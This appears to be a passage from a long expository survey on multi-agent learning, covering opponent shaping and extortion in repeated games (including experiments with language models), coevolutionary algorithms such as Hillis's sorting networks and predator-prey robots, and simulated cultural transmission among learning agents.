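In Foerster and colleagues' version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but repetition lets players reward cooperation and punish defection. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Naive learners usually end up defecting because each treats the other's policy as fixed, and a policy that starts out random does little to punish defection.

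Opponent shaping starts from a forecast of the other agent's next learning step. Foerster and colleagues' learner, known as LOLA, assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step

Δθ² = η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

where θ again stands for an agent's parameters and V for its expected return, ∇₂ is the gradient in θ², and η is agent 2's step size. Agent 1 then maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + η∇₂V²). If the step is small, this is approximately

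V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (η∇₂V²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

The added term multiplies agent 2's next step by the effect of such a step on agent 1's return. Foerster and colleagues differentiate the sum with respect to θ¹. In the added term they count only the influence of θ¹ on agent 2's step, which gives the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

Without its last term, this is naive learning. In the last term, ∇₂V¹ is the direction in which a change in θ² would benefit agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how agent 2's learning step changes with θ¹. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 benefits if agent 2 cooperates, and it can make cooperation more rewarding for agent 2 by copying agent 2's previous move in each round.

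In one-round matching pennies, LOLA's extra term adds −16δηa to A's update and −16δηb to B's, which pushes both players towards the equilibrium. Leaning towards heads may win A more now, but B can learn to exploit it. If δ and η are both 0.05, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 4% per step, whereas under naive learning it grows by 4%. In the repeated game, 98.8% of LOLA learners reached the equilibrium policy.

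In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 81% of LOLA learners learned to play tit-for-tat when they could compute gradients exactly, and 66% did when they had to estimate them from play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts such results as rediscoveries of strategies that game theorists already knew. In another comparison, two naive learners averaged −1.99 each per round, and two LOLA learners averaged −1.04 each. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other. A more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA gained nothing from doing so. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA learner, which averaged −1.14.

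These results depend on access to the other agent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent each get a point for taking any coin, but an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to infer the other's parameters from its behaviour.

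LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA learners meet, because each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each learner expects to shape the other without being shaped, and notes that LOLA can move away from stable outcomes. *LOQA* (2024) lists several repairs, including COLA, which tries to make the two learners' assumptions consistent, and a method that blends LOLA with a more stable form of look-ahead.

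### Strategies that tie two payoffs together

A player can also steer a learner with a policy that never changes. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. These are called zero-determinant strategies.

Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, and A wants to earn exactly twice as much as B. A can use this rule:

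| Last round | A earned | B earned | A's payoff minus twice B's | A now cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Only A cooperated | −1 | 3 | −7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Only B cooperated | 3 | −1 | 5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column starts from A's previous move, 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and adds a tenth of the column before it. Over a long game A's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the amounts added must average to zero. A's payoff minus twice B's must therefore average to zero too.

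If B always defects, both earn nothing. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in five rounds out of seven, and A earns 2.29 per round and B 1.14, whereas two steady cooperators would earn 2 each. B can't do better against A, so a learner that raises its own payoff will tend towards always cooperating. Press and Dyson call this extortion. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, but it makes the payoffs equal, so B can raise its payoff only by raising A's by the same amount.

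*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to games whose state changes from round to round, and gave an agent a way to learn such a strategy. The agent, called an "enforcer", trains one neural network to choose actions and another to keep a kind of running tally of the imbalance between payoffs, adjusting both so that later rounds offset any imbalance. After playing the prisoner's dilemma against 100 random opponents, an enforcer aiming for equal payoffs had learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

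McAvoy and colleagues also paired an enforcer with a selfish learner in a game where most rounds had no effect on payoffs. Over 100 runs, both players' average payoffs rose, but slowly, because some learners got stuck. In a stalled run that they examined, the enforcer's policy rewarded cooperation, but the learner had not learned to cooperate. An enforcer can align the incentives, but its partner must learn well enough to respond to them. The enforcer also gives up trying to earn more than its partner.

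Two extortioners do badly against each other. If A enforces V_A = 2V_B and B enforces V_B = 2V_A, both payoffs must be zero, and both players end up defecting.

### When both sides shape

That result assumes that neither extortioner can change. If B can still learn, it can earn 1.14 by cooperating with A's extortion, rather than nothing by holding out, and A has the same reason to give way to B. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that learning extortioners do move toward cooperation.

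The agents designed by Meulemans and colleagues treat a partner's whole course of learning as one long game. An agent plays several episodes, watches the partner change between them, and learns to maximise its total reward across all of them. It is difficult to work out how much each action contributes to that total. If a naive partner learns from a batch of B parallel games, one action in one game changes the partner's update by only about 1/B, but the changed partner then plays in all B games. Their method therefore credits each action with later rewards from the whole batch. M-FOS, an earlier method that also needs no model of the partner's learning rule, gives current rewards too much weight. In tests by Meulemans and colleagues with neural networks, groups that learned with M-FOS all ended up defecting.

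Meulemans and colleagues found that a learning-aware agent extorts a naive one, but that two extorting agents learn to cooperate when they keep learning against each other. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents did not escape mutual defection. Without naive learners, no agent could observe a partner changing in response to how it was treated, so none could learn that rewarding cooperation works. In mixed groups, naive partners made it worthwhile to shape a partner's behavior, and other learning-aware agents resisted extortion.

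This also explains why LOLA works and when it fails. A LOLA learner simulates its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's parameters. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated opponent still behaves much like the real opponent, which is also a shaper, and the pair learns to cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the simulated opponent becomes easy to exploit, so both agents learn to extort and both receive low rewards.

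In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without designating any agent as naive. They trained sequence models, networks that condition each move on the history so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy, with no label identifying the opponent. Agents learned to work out whom they were facing and adapt within the game. This made them open to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze one such agent, a new learner learned to extort it. Two of these extortioners learned to cooperate when trained further against each other. Agents defected when they trained without the varied opponents or when labels identified their opponents.

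The most direct evidence of exploitation comes from Lee, Wang and colleagues' *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026). They trained a network to produce policy updates from an agent's own experience alone. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive partner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent using the network, the shaper, cooperated in 16.4%. When they reran the matches with the shaper's final policy fixed from the start, the partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The changes in the shaper's policy over time had therefore produced the partner's cooperation, whereas a fixed policy is enough for Press and Dyson's extortion.

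The same update rule reached 99.8% cooperation with a copy of itself in the final rounds. This is weaker evidence that selfish shapers cooperate, because Lee and colleagues rewarded each agent with the average of both payoffs when training it against a copy. They also ran tournaments that included M-FOS and SHAPER, two shapers trained only against naive learners. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, M-FOS and SHAPER kept driving straight. Lee and colleagues' agent did not swerve for them either, so they mostly crashed.

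### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping with gemma-2-2b, a small open language model. A naive partner updated its parameters after every 20-round game, and the shaper updated only after five such games. The shaper saw the last round and a running count of past outcomes. A control showed that extra information about past rounds did not produce the effect by itself. The table gives average payoffs per round after training:

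| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hare is the safer choice. Nine in ten naive pairs settled for hares, but every pair with a shaper hunted the stag. Whether shaping helped the partner depended largely on the incentives. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was the shaper's best outcome, the shaper's partner earned 2.86.

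The partner received a payoff of 0.10 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, though it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. It was therefore failing to pursue its own interest, unlike the victim of Press and Dyson's extortion, whose best reply is to cooperate. A better learner might have escaped exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues used only one small model, which chose each move with a single token (a word or piece of a word) and could not negotiate.

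Language models may not consider their influence on a partner. *SODE* (2026) reports reasoning by Qwen3, an open model, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model estimated the probability p that its opponent would cooperate, compared an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, and chose to defect. This calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores how defecting affects p in later rounds.

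Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this worse. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models in three social dilemmas, each model for its own reward, and greedy play resulted in all three. LOLA was not a practical remedy, because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. They used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces agent 1's action at time t in proportion to

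A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

Here A¹ₜ is how much better than expected agent 1 does after the moves at time t, A²ₜ is the same for agent 2, γ is the time discount and β sets the strength of shaping. If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and the rule reinforces actions that help agent 2; otherwise it reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The method thus trains a form of reciprocity in which agents punish by withholding cooperation.

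Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with one another and resisted greedy players. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a naive agent against it, the naive agent learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it. Greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that had no such training and cooperated too readily. Advantage Alignment needs access to the other agent's rewards during training, but not afterwards. This access is easy to arrange when one developer trains both agents, and much harder when rival companies own them.

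Deployed language models often learn only in context, with their parameters fixed. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) therefore shapes the other agent's beliefs instead of its parameters. The method improved behaviour in controlled games with mixed motives. In more complex games with hidden roles, the method was sensitive to the quality of the network that estimates future rewards.

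## Simulated evolution with competing populations

Simulated evolution improves a population of candidate solutions by scoring them and replacing the weakest with altered copies of the rest. In coevolution, each candidate's score, or fitness, depends on another population that is also evolving. The learners in the previous section each adjusted their own parameters, and LOLA needed to predict how its partner would learn. Here candidates usually stay fixed and the population learns instead, which requires only the results of contests.

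### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used coevolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network can sort any three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. A network that sorts every row of 0s and 1s will sort any row of numbers, so a full check takes 2³ = 8 tests for three numbers and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for sixteen.

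Hillis wanted to find the sorting network for sixteen numbers with the fewest exchanges. The best one known in 1962 had 65, and by 1969 people had designed one with 60. Hillis first ran evolution without an opposing population. He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, where each mated with a near neighbour, and gave them all the 32 opening exchanges that most of the best known networks share. A network's fitness was the percentage of sampled test rows it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population produced the next generation. The best network from these runs had 65 exchanges. Progress usually stopped after a few imperfect types took over different parts of the grid and crosses between them failed.

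One problem was that most tests had become too easy. If the three-number network loses its last exchange, it fails on only one of the eight rows of 0s and 1s (1, 1, 0), so a random test misses the fault seven times out of eight. If a larger network fails on one row in a thousand, fifteen random tests have only about a 1.5% chance of catching it.

Hillis therefore added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test rows and tested the network at the same place on the grid. The network's fitness depended on how many of those tests it passed, and the parasite's fitness was the number the network failed. Tests that every network passed died out. When a type of network with a fault became common, tests that exposed the fault spread, and the type lost its advantage.

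With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges, four fewer than without them and one more than the best human design. These runs showed no tendency to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. Each generation also took less computing, since a few well-chosen tests were enough. But Hillis reports only the best network from each method, not the spread across runs. He also tried tests that varied without evolving but gives no results for them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests evolving and how much from their changing at all.

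### Creatures that compete for a block

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose bodies and behaviour could both change. A creature was a set of jointed blocks, with a network of simple computing elements that moved the joints. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube in a simulated world with gravity and friction, and after eight seconds the program measured how far each was from the cube. If those distances were d₁ and d₂, the first creature's fitness was

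f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

and the second creature's was 2 − f₁. A creature one unit from the cube would score 1.5 against an opponent three units away. It could therefore gain by pushing its opponent back as well as by getting closer itself. Populations typically had 300 members, of which a fifth survived each generation. Most runs had two species, and each creature faced the best member of the other species from the generation before.

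Some creatures crawled or rolled to the cube and others fell on it. Once both species could reach it, some creatures evolved ways to block the opponent, such as covering the cube or carrying it off. When Sims played the best creatures from many runs against one another, the winner swept the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead switched between the two species many times. In another run, one species succeeded early and the other never evolved an effective counter. Most creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did.

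Sims had no simple measure of overall success, so he compared different ways of pairing opponents by how interesting the results looked. He could not use fitness because two opponents' scores always add up to 2. If both species improve at the same rate, their average scores stay at 1, as they would if neither had changed. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

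### How coevolution fails

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, avoided this problem by using games in which each player is just one or more numbers, and higher numbers are better. Anyone can then compare how well a player does in contests with how good it actually is. Noble describes the games and their results in a lecture, *Co-evolutionary Design II*.

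In the simplest version, each player is one number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. There are two populations of 25, and each player meets 15 members of the other population. Both populations climbed to the maximum. When each player met only one opponent, however, the populations periodically lost contact, which researchers call disengagement. Suppose one population's numbers all lie between 60 and 70 and the other's between 30 and 40. Every player in the first population wins every contest. A 40 then scores no better than a 30, so selection cannot favor higher numbers, and both populations drift until they overlap again. Meeting more opponents makes disengagement less likely. A player that can beat one opponent in ten has a 79% chance of at least one win in 15 contests, but only a 10% chance in a single contest.

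Another remedy is to limit the reward for being hard to beat. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) borrows the idea from natural parasites, which can lose by harming their hosts too much. For example, a set of tests might score highest if it defeated three quarters of the sorting networks, and lower if it defeated all of them. Noble describes the aim as rewarding parasites for telling their hosts apart. The method helped in a simple model, and results with sorting networks suggested it could help in practical problems too.

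In the next game each player has ten numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher value on the number where the two differ most. A mutant that gains 20 points on one number and loses 10 on each of the other nine therefore beats its parent, although its total has fallen by 70. Populations in this game specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no all-rounders evolved. Populations can also forget abilities, because a number that decides no current contest can fall without affecting the player's results. The ability is then missing when an opponent appears that tests it.

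Cycling appears when the number on which two players are most similar decides the contest. Three players with two numbers each are enough:

| Player | First number | Second number | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 50 | Z |
| Y | 10 | 60 | X |
| Z | 20 | 40 | Y |

Y beats X on the second number, Z beats Y on the first, and X beats Z on the second. If Y replaces X and Z then replaces Y, the population has improved twice by its own measure, yet Z is worse than X on both numbers. Noble notes that selection itself can lower quality in this game, so the decline isn't due to chance. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, regard as one of the features that distinguish coevolution from ordinary evolution.

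### Predators, prey and the measurement of progress

Cycles of this kind also arose between robots. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano simulated two small wheeled robots in a walled arena 47 cm square. The predator had a camera. The prey could sense only objects within 3 or 4 cm, but it could move twice as fast. A small neural network controlled each robot, and evolution set its connection strengths. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey scored 1. There were 100 predators and 100 prey, and each one met the best opponents from the ten previous generations. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times, for 100 generations each time.

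Prey that waited by a wall were easy targets for predators that chased. Fast-moving prey could outrun a chaser, but they often ran into predators that stayed put and attacked at close range. These stationary predators never caught prey that sat still by a wall, so each side kept returning to old strategies. In the best run, the prey took up fast movement in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98.

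To test whether the robots were improving, Nolfi and Floreano played the best robot of every generation against the best opponents of all 100 generations, a test they call the Master Tournament. In an arms race, later predators and prey should both beat earlier opponents. The scores, averaged over the ten runs, did not rise across generations. A related method by Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller tests each generation only against its opponents' ancestors.

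Old opponents can also help during training. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a Hall of Fame, an archive of the best individual from every generation, so that a strategy cannot spread if it beats current opponents but loses to earlier ones. When Nolfi and Floreano drew the ten opponents at random from all earlier generations, Master Tournament scores rose steadily and ended close to the maximum. Robots from these runs also tended to beat robots from the ordinary runs, though by less than expected from the scores.

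The archive leaves little pressure to respond to the other population's current behavior, because by generation 100 only about one opponent in ten comes from the last ten generations. This drawback became apparent when Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera. The prey could now improve their escapes instead of switching strategy, and ordinary coevolution made steady progress. Adding the Hall of Fame raised Master Tournament scores further, but the robots from ordinary coevolution tended to beat the Hall of Fame robots in direct matches.

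These two results can both be true because each Master Tournament uses only opponents from its own run. A high score shows that a robot beats those opponents, but is little evidence of how it would do against robots from other runs. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon worked with creatures like those of Sims. They also warn that a creature that beats its ancestors is not necessarily better overall. They found that progress was steadier but more limited with a Hall of Fame.

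Nolfi and Floreano also asked whether coevolution could produce anything that evolution against a fixed opponent could not. They used an arena with obstacles and gave both robots lamps and light sensors. They then froze the best prey from each of ten coevolution runs and evolved new predators against each one. In eight cases, the best new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. The first predators almost always scored zero, so selection could rarely favor one over another. In nine of the ten runs, the predators that had coevolved with the prey caught it at least 25% of the time.

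Champions that had stopped evolving were otherwise easy to beat. New prey soon learned to escape any single coevolved predator, and in the three simpler set-ups both new predators and new prey reached near-perfect scores against a fixed opponent. Even a strategy that worked against many opponents had some simple counter-strategy. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that where no strategy works against every opponent, cycling through strategies may be the best a population can do.

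They repeated only the basic experiment on physical robots. Performance was similar, though noise in the sensors and motors eliminated some fragile strategies. *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, by Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, likewise reports effective chases and escapes within a few generations.

### Backgammon and mediocrity

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) reduced coevolution to a champion and one challenger. They wanted to explain the success of TD-Gammon, a program by IBM's Gerald Tesauro that had learned backgammon through reinforcement learning against itself. They suspected that self-play and the nature of the game mattered more than the learning method, so they tried the weakest method they could.

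Their player was a neural network that rated positions, with 3,980 weights that all started at zero. In each generation, they made a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights. The two played up to four games. To reduce the effect of luck, the games were in pairs that used the same dice rolls with the sides reversed. If the challenger won three, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Researchers call this procedure hill climbing.

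To measure progress, Pollack and Blair tested the champion against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. The champion's win rate against it rose from zero to about 33% in 20,000 generations and then began to fall. As the champion improved, challengers beat it more often, because a small change to a good network usually produces another good one. Four games were too few to show which network was better, so the champion drifted. Requiring challengers to win five games out of six, and later seven out of eight, reduced the drift. After 100,000 generations the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and the best player they evolved won about 45%.

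The timing of the stricter rules mattered a great deal. Of ten further runs on the same schedule, only one produced a competitive player. When Pollack and Blair instead tightened the rule whenever challengers succeeded more than 15% of the time, all ten runs produced one.

They also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, which were their own champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Players learned quickly against the weakest champion until they were winning routinely, but learned slowly against the strongest until they were able to win. Averaged over four runs, self-play produced better players than training against any of the champions, because the opponent was always the player's equal.

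Equal opponents can also keep each other from improving. Pollack and Blair describe learning as a game between a teacher, who gains by exposing weaknesses, and a student, who gains by avoiding correction. When two students teach each other, both can avoid correction by playing for draws, by always playing the same kind of game, or by taking turns to lose. Pollack and Blair call these outcomes "mediocre stable states". They are Nash equilibria of the learning game, but both players would do badly against an unfamiliar opponent.

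Backgammon makes such arrangements difficult. It has no draws, and the dice keep producing unfamiliar positions. While the two sides' pieces can still block each other, each side's chance of winning typically stays between about 15% and 85%, so an early blunder rarely decides the game. This explanation is plausible, but Pollack and Blair did not test it by changing the rules.

They also concluded that TD-Gammon's learning method was not essential to its success. Tesauro disagreed in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998). He played his networks from 1992 against Pubeval, and one with as many hidden units as the hill climber won 55.7% of 10,000 games. He estimated the gap between the two at 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average human player and a world-class one. His own attempt at hill climbing reached only 41%, with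 weights that stayed so small that the network could do little more than add up its inputs, without accounting for how they interact. Self-play gave the hill climber suitable opponents, but hill climbing limited what it could learn from them.

Outside opponents can keep evolving players from competing only with one another. Pollack and several colleagues put the game Tron on the internet, so that programs evolved by playing against people. In Tron, each player leaves a wall behind it and loses by running into a wall. The game attracted many more visitors than they had expected, and the programs became able to beat people who played in a wide range of ways. People are varied opponents, but they make a program's progress hard to measure. They improve with practice and choose when to stop playing, so a program's win rate can change even when the program has not.

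### Language models that write competing programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combined an archive of old opponents with an external measure of performance. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to crash one another. Any cell can hold code or data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions and even its own. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote new warriors and proposed changes to existing ones, and a simulator scored the results. To keep the search varied, the method stored the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many parallel processes it started and how much memory it used.

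In the first experiment, warriors evolved against fixed opponents, with a separate run for each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of these opponents. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them, so most had learned to defeat one particular opponent.

In the main experiment, each run started from one of 96 human-written warriors and evolved a champion to beat it. The next champion had to do well in a battle against both, and each later one faced the original warrior and all earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of these human-written warriors. One of the evolved warriors they highlighted beat 80% of the human-written ones.

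To test what the archive contributed, the researchers varied how many earlier champions each new one faced. With ten opponents instead of one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions fell by 77%. Champions became more general in both cases. But every round also started its search from all the earlier champions, so even the runs with one opponent kept old programs to build on.

Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human-written warriors, though their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by pooling many runs. It suggests that there is a general way of playing Core War that works well against many opponents. The predator and prey robots mostly seem to have lacked such a strategy.

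Old champions in this design never change, so the newcomer in each round adapts to opponents that cannot adapt back. Each new champion also makes up a smaller share of the opponents the next one faces, so the challenge changes less with each round. Kumar and colleagues propose that later work let many warriors evolve at the same time.

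## Simulated populations and robots that pass on learned behaviour

Competing populations train one another by being difficult opponents. Around 1990, artificial life researchers also began simulating populations whose members learn during their lives and leave something behind for the next generation to learn from.

Hutchins and Hazlehurst (1991), in *Learning in the Cultural Process*, asked whether such a population could discover a regularity that none of its members could learn alone. Their example was a band of hunter-gatherers who collect shellfish. A trip to the beach is most worthwhile around the new and full moon, when low tides are lowest. But judging the tide takes hours of watching, and clouds often hide the moon, so one person may never see enough to connect the moon's phase with the tides.

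### Learning from records

Each agent in the simulation had a small neural network that predicted the tide from two numbers, which showed how much of the left and right halves of the moon was visible. The tidal range is large at new moon, when both numbers are 0, and at full moon, when both are 1. It is small at the quarters, when only one half is visible. The network therefore had to learn to detect whether the two numbers matched. This problem, known as exclusive or, is difficult for small networks because neither number predicts the tide on its own.

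Each agent observed the moon and tide together only 260 times. In trials with single networks, the chance of learning the rule from fewer than about 1,800 observations was close to zero. Before these observations, the agent studied an artefact, a record that a member of the previous generation had made. The artefact had four pairs of symbols, each giving a phase of the moon and the tide its maker expected. The agent went through it 750 times, for a total of 3,000 lessons. Two other networks, which Hutchins and Hazlehurst had trained on a fixed vocabulary, translated the symbols into the kind of numbers the agent would have got from the sky and the sea. Before it died, the agent made its own artefact. Its successor started with random connections instead of inheriting the agent's.

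The first generations studied meaningless artefacts, and no agent learned the rule. But agents differed by chance in their starting connections and the days they observed, so some artefacts were slightly better than others. When learners tended to choose artefacts whose makers predicted well, almost every agent in later generations learned the rule, even though these agents had no more lessons or ability than the first generations. When learners chose at random, the population improved more slowly and could lose some of what it had learned.

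The artefacts also made learning easier because they covered only the four main phases, on which Hutchins and Hazlehurst tested the agents. And the program measured each maker's accuracy, whereas a real learner would have to judge for itself whose record to trust.

### Copying a teacher's outputs

Most later simulations leave out the written record and train the pupil on the teacher's outputs. Both networks receive the same input, and the program adjusts the pupil's connections to bring its output y closer to the teacher's output t. In the simplest version, called the delta rule, the connection from an input x changes by

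Δw = η(t − y)x

where η sets the speed of learning. If t is 0.9, y is 0.2 and η is 0.3, a connection from an active input (x = 1) rises by 0.21. In the full form of this design, evolution supplies each newborn's network, teaching changes it during life, and the most successful agents teach the next generation.

Acerbi and Parisi (2006), in *Cultural Transmission Between and Within Generations*, removed genetic inheritance to see what teaching could do by itself. Their 100 agents gained energy by eating edible mushrooms and lost it by eating poisonous ones. All started with random connections. While young, each copied teachers from among the five most successful agents of the previous generation, across 1,200 inputs. Each of a teacher's three outputs had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random number, so about 180 of the 3,600 values a pupil received were random.

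Good foraging emerged over the generations and remained stable. Without the random values, the population never foraged better than the best agents of the first generation. Most copying errors made a pupil worse than its teacher, but a few made it better, and those pupils became teachers. Copying errors thus played the same role as mutation in genetic evolution, as they did for the pure copiers in Rendell's tournament.

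Acerbi and Parisi then let agents learn from the best of their own generation. When all teaching came from peers, no useful behaviour emerged, because every agent started out ignorant and each generation's discoveries were lost when it died. But in a population with no random copying errors, agents did best when they chose a peer as teacher 60% of the time, because peers supplied the variety that errors would otherwise have provided.

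Learning from peers also helped when the environment changed. After 100 generations, Acerbi and Parisi made the edible mushrooms poisonous and the poisonous ones edible. Agents that chose peers 30% of the time recovered much faster than agents that learned only from the previous generation. When the tendency to copy peers was heritable, it fell while the environment was stable and rose after the reversal. But a complete reversal is the worst case for learning from elders, since a newborn with random connections does better than the elders' best pupil. Acerbi and Parisi did not test a gradual change, which would leave more of the old knowledge worth copying. They also suggest that peers are a more useful source of variety than random errors, but they did not compare equal amounts of the two.

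### Practice after copying

An agent that closely copies its teacher can still perform badly. In *Social learning and cultural evolution in embodied and situated agents*, Acerbi and Nolfi simulated wheeled agents that had to approach two kinds of food and avoid two kinds of poison. The agents learned by making random changes to their networks and mostly keeping those that helped. Only two of ten agents that learned alone for 100,000 cycles came to distinguish food from poison reliably.

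The best of the ten then became a teacher. Its pupils received the same sensory input as the teacher and kept changes that brought their outputs closer to the teacher's. Some copied only its movements, and others also copied how it classified objects. On average, pupils did better than agents that learned alone. But a seemingly negligible error in its outputs could ruin a pupil's foraging, because each slightly wrong movement changed what the pupil saw next.

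Pupils did much better when they copied for the first half of their lives and then gradually shifted to practising for themselves than when they only copied. The difference grew when the best pupil of each generation taught the next. Performance declined from one generation to the next when pupils only copied, but rose when they also practised. The best agent of the second generation still approached one kind of poison in about 10% of cases, while the best agent of the tenth never did.

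Every agent in these comparisons had the same 100,000 cycles, so the later generations benefited from what their predecessors had learned. A single agent with ten lifetimes of practice might have done as well. The pupils also had direct access to the teacher's motor commands, which an animal or robot would have to infer by watching.

### What teaching does to inherited skill

When evolution and teaching operate together, teaching affects which genes survive. Curran and O'Riordan's *The Effects of Cultural Learning in Populations of Neural Networks* compares populations that only evolved with populations that also had teachers. Genes determined the size, wiring and connection strengths of each network. The best tenth of each generation taught the next, and each pupil adjusted its signals to match its teacher's over five rounds of correction. These changes did not alter the pupil's genes.

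The agents played against a program that made no mistakes after a random first move, and they scored higher the longer they lasted. Average fitness over the whole run was 0.80 with evolution alone and 0.87 with teaching in tic-tac-toe, and 0.54 and 0.66 in connect-four. But newborns in taught populations played worse than those in untaught ones. Selection acted on agents only after they had been taught, so it did little to preserve inborn skill that a teacher could supply. A population can therefore come to depend on its teachers even as its performance improves.

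Teaching also kept the populations more genetically varied. In *Increasing Population Diversity Through Cultural Learning*, Curran and O'Riordan measured this diversity on a scale from 0 to 1, in 20 runs per condition. They added a third task, 5-bit parity, in which a network must determine whether five binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. Teaching improved performance on this task too, and it raised average diversity from 0.28 to 0.36 in parity, from 0.66 to 0.76 in tic-tac-toe and from 0.27 to 0.46 in connect-four.

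Curran and O'Riordan suggest that this variety may explain the better performance, since it gives evolution more to choose from. But if lessons hide differences in inherited skill, selection removes fewer genes, and variety could persist without improving performance. The untaught agents did not learn at all during their lives, so the experiment cannot show whether a teacher is better than the same amount of practice alone. The model also imposed no penalty for teaching, and Curran and O'Riordan note that a penalty might have changed the results markedly.

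### Whom to learn from

In all the previous simulations, pupils learned from successful teachers, but the number of teachers per pupil differed. Bartoli, Catto and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Social Learning in Evolved Artificial Life*, varied this number directly. As in Le's model, inheritance fixed some of an agent's settings at 0 or 1 and left others open for learning. Fitness was the share of 1s. A pupil filled each open setting with the value most common among its teachers.

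In the hardest case, with 1,000 settings and a population of 100, the best agent had a fitness of 0.98 after 400 generations when pupils learned from the ten best agents. Its fitness was 0.93 when pupils learned only from the best agent, and 0.91 when they learned from one random teacher or individually. With 100 settings, every method reached the maximum fitness.

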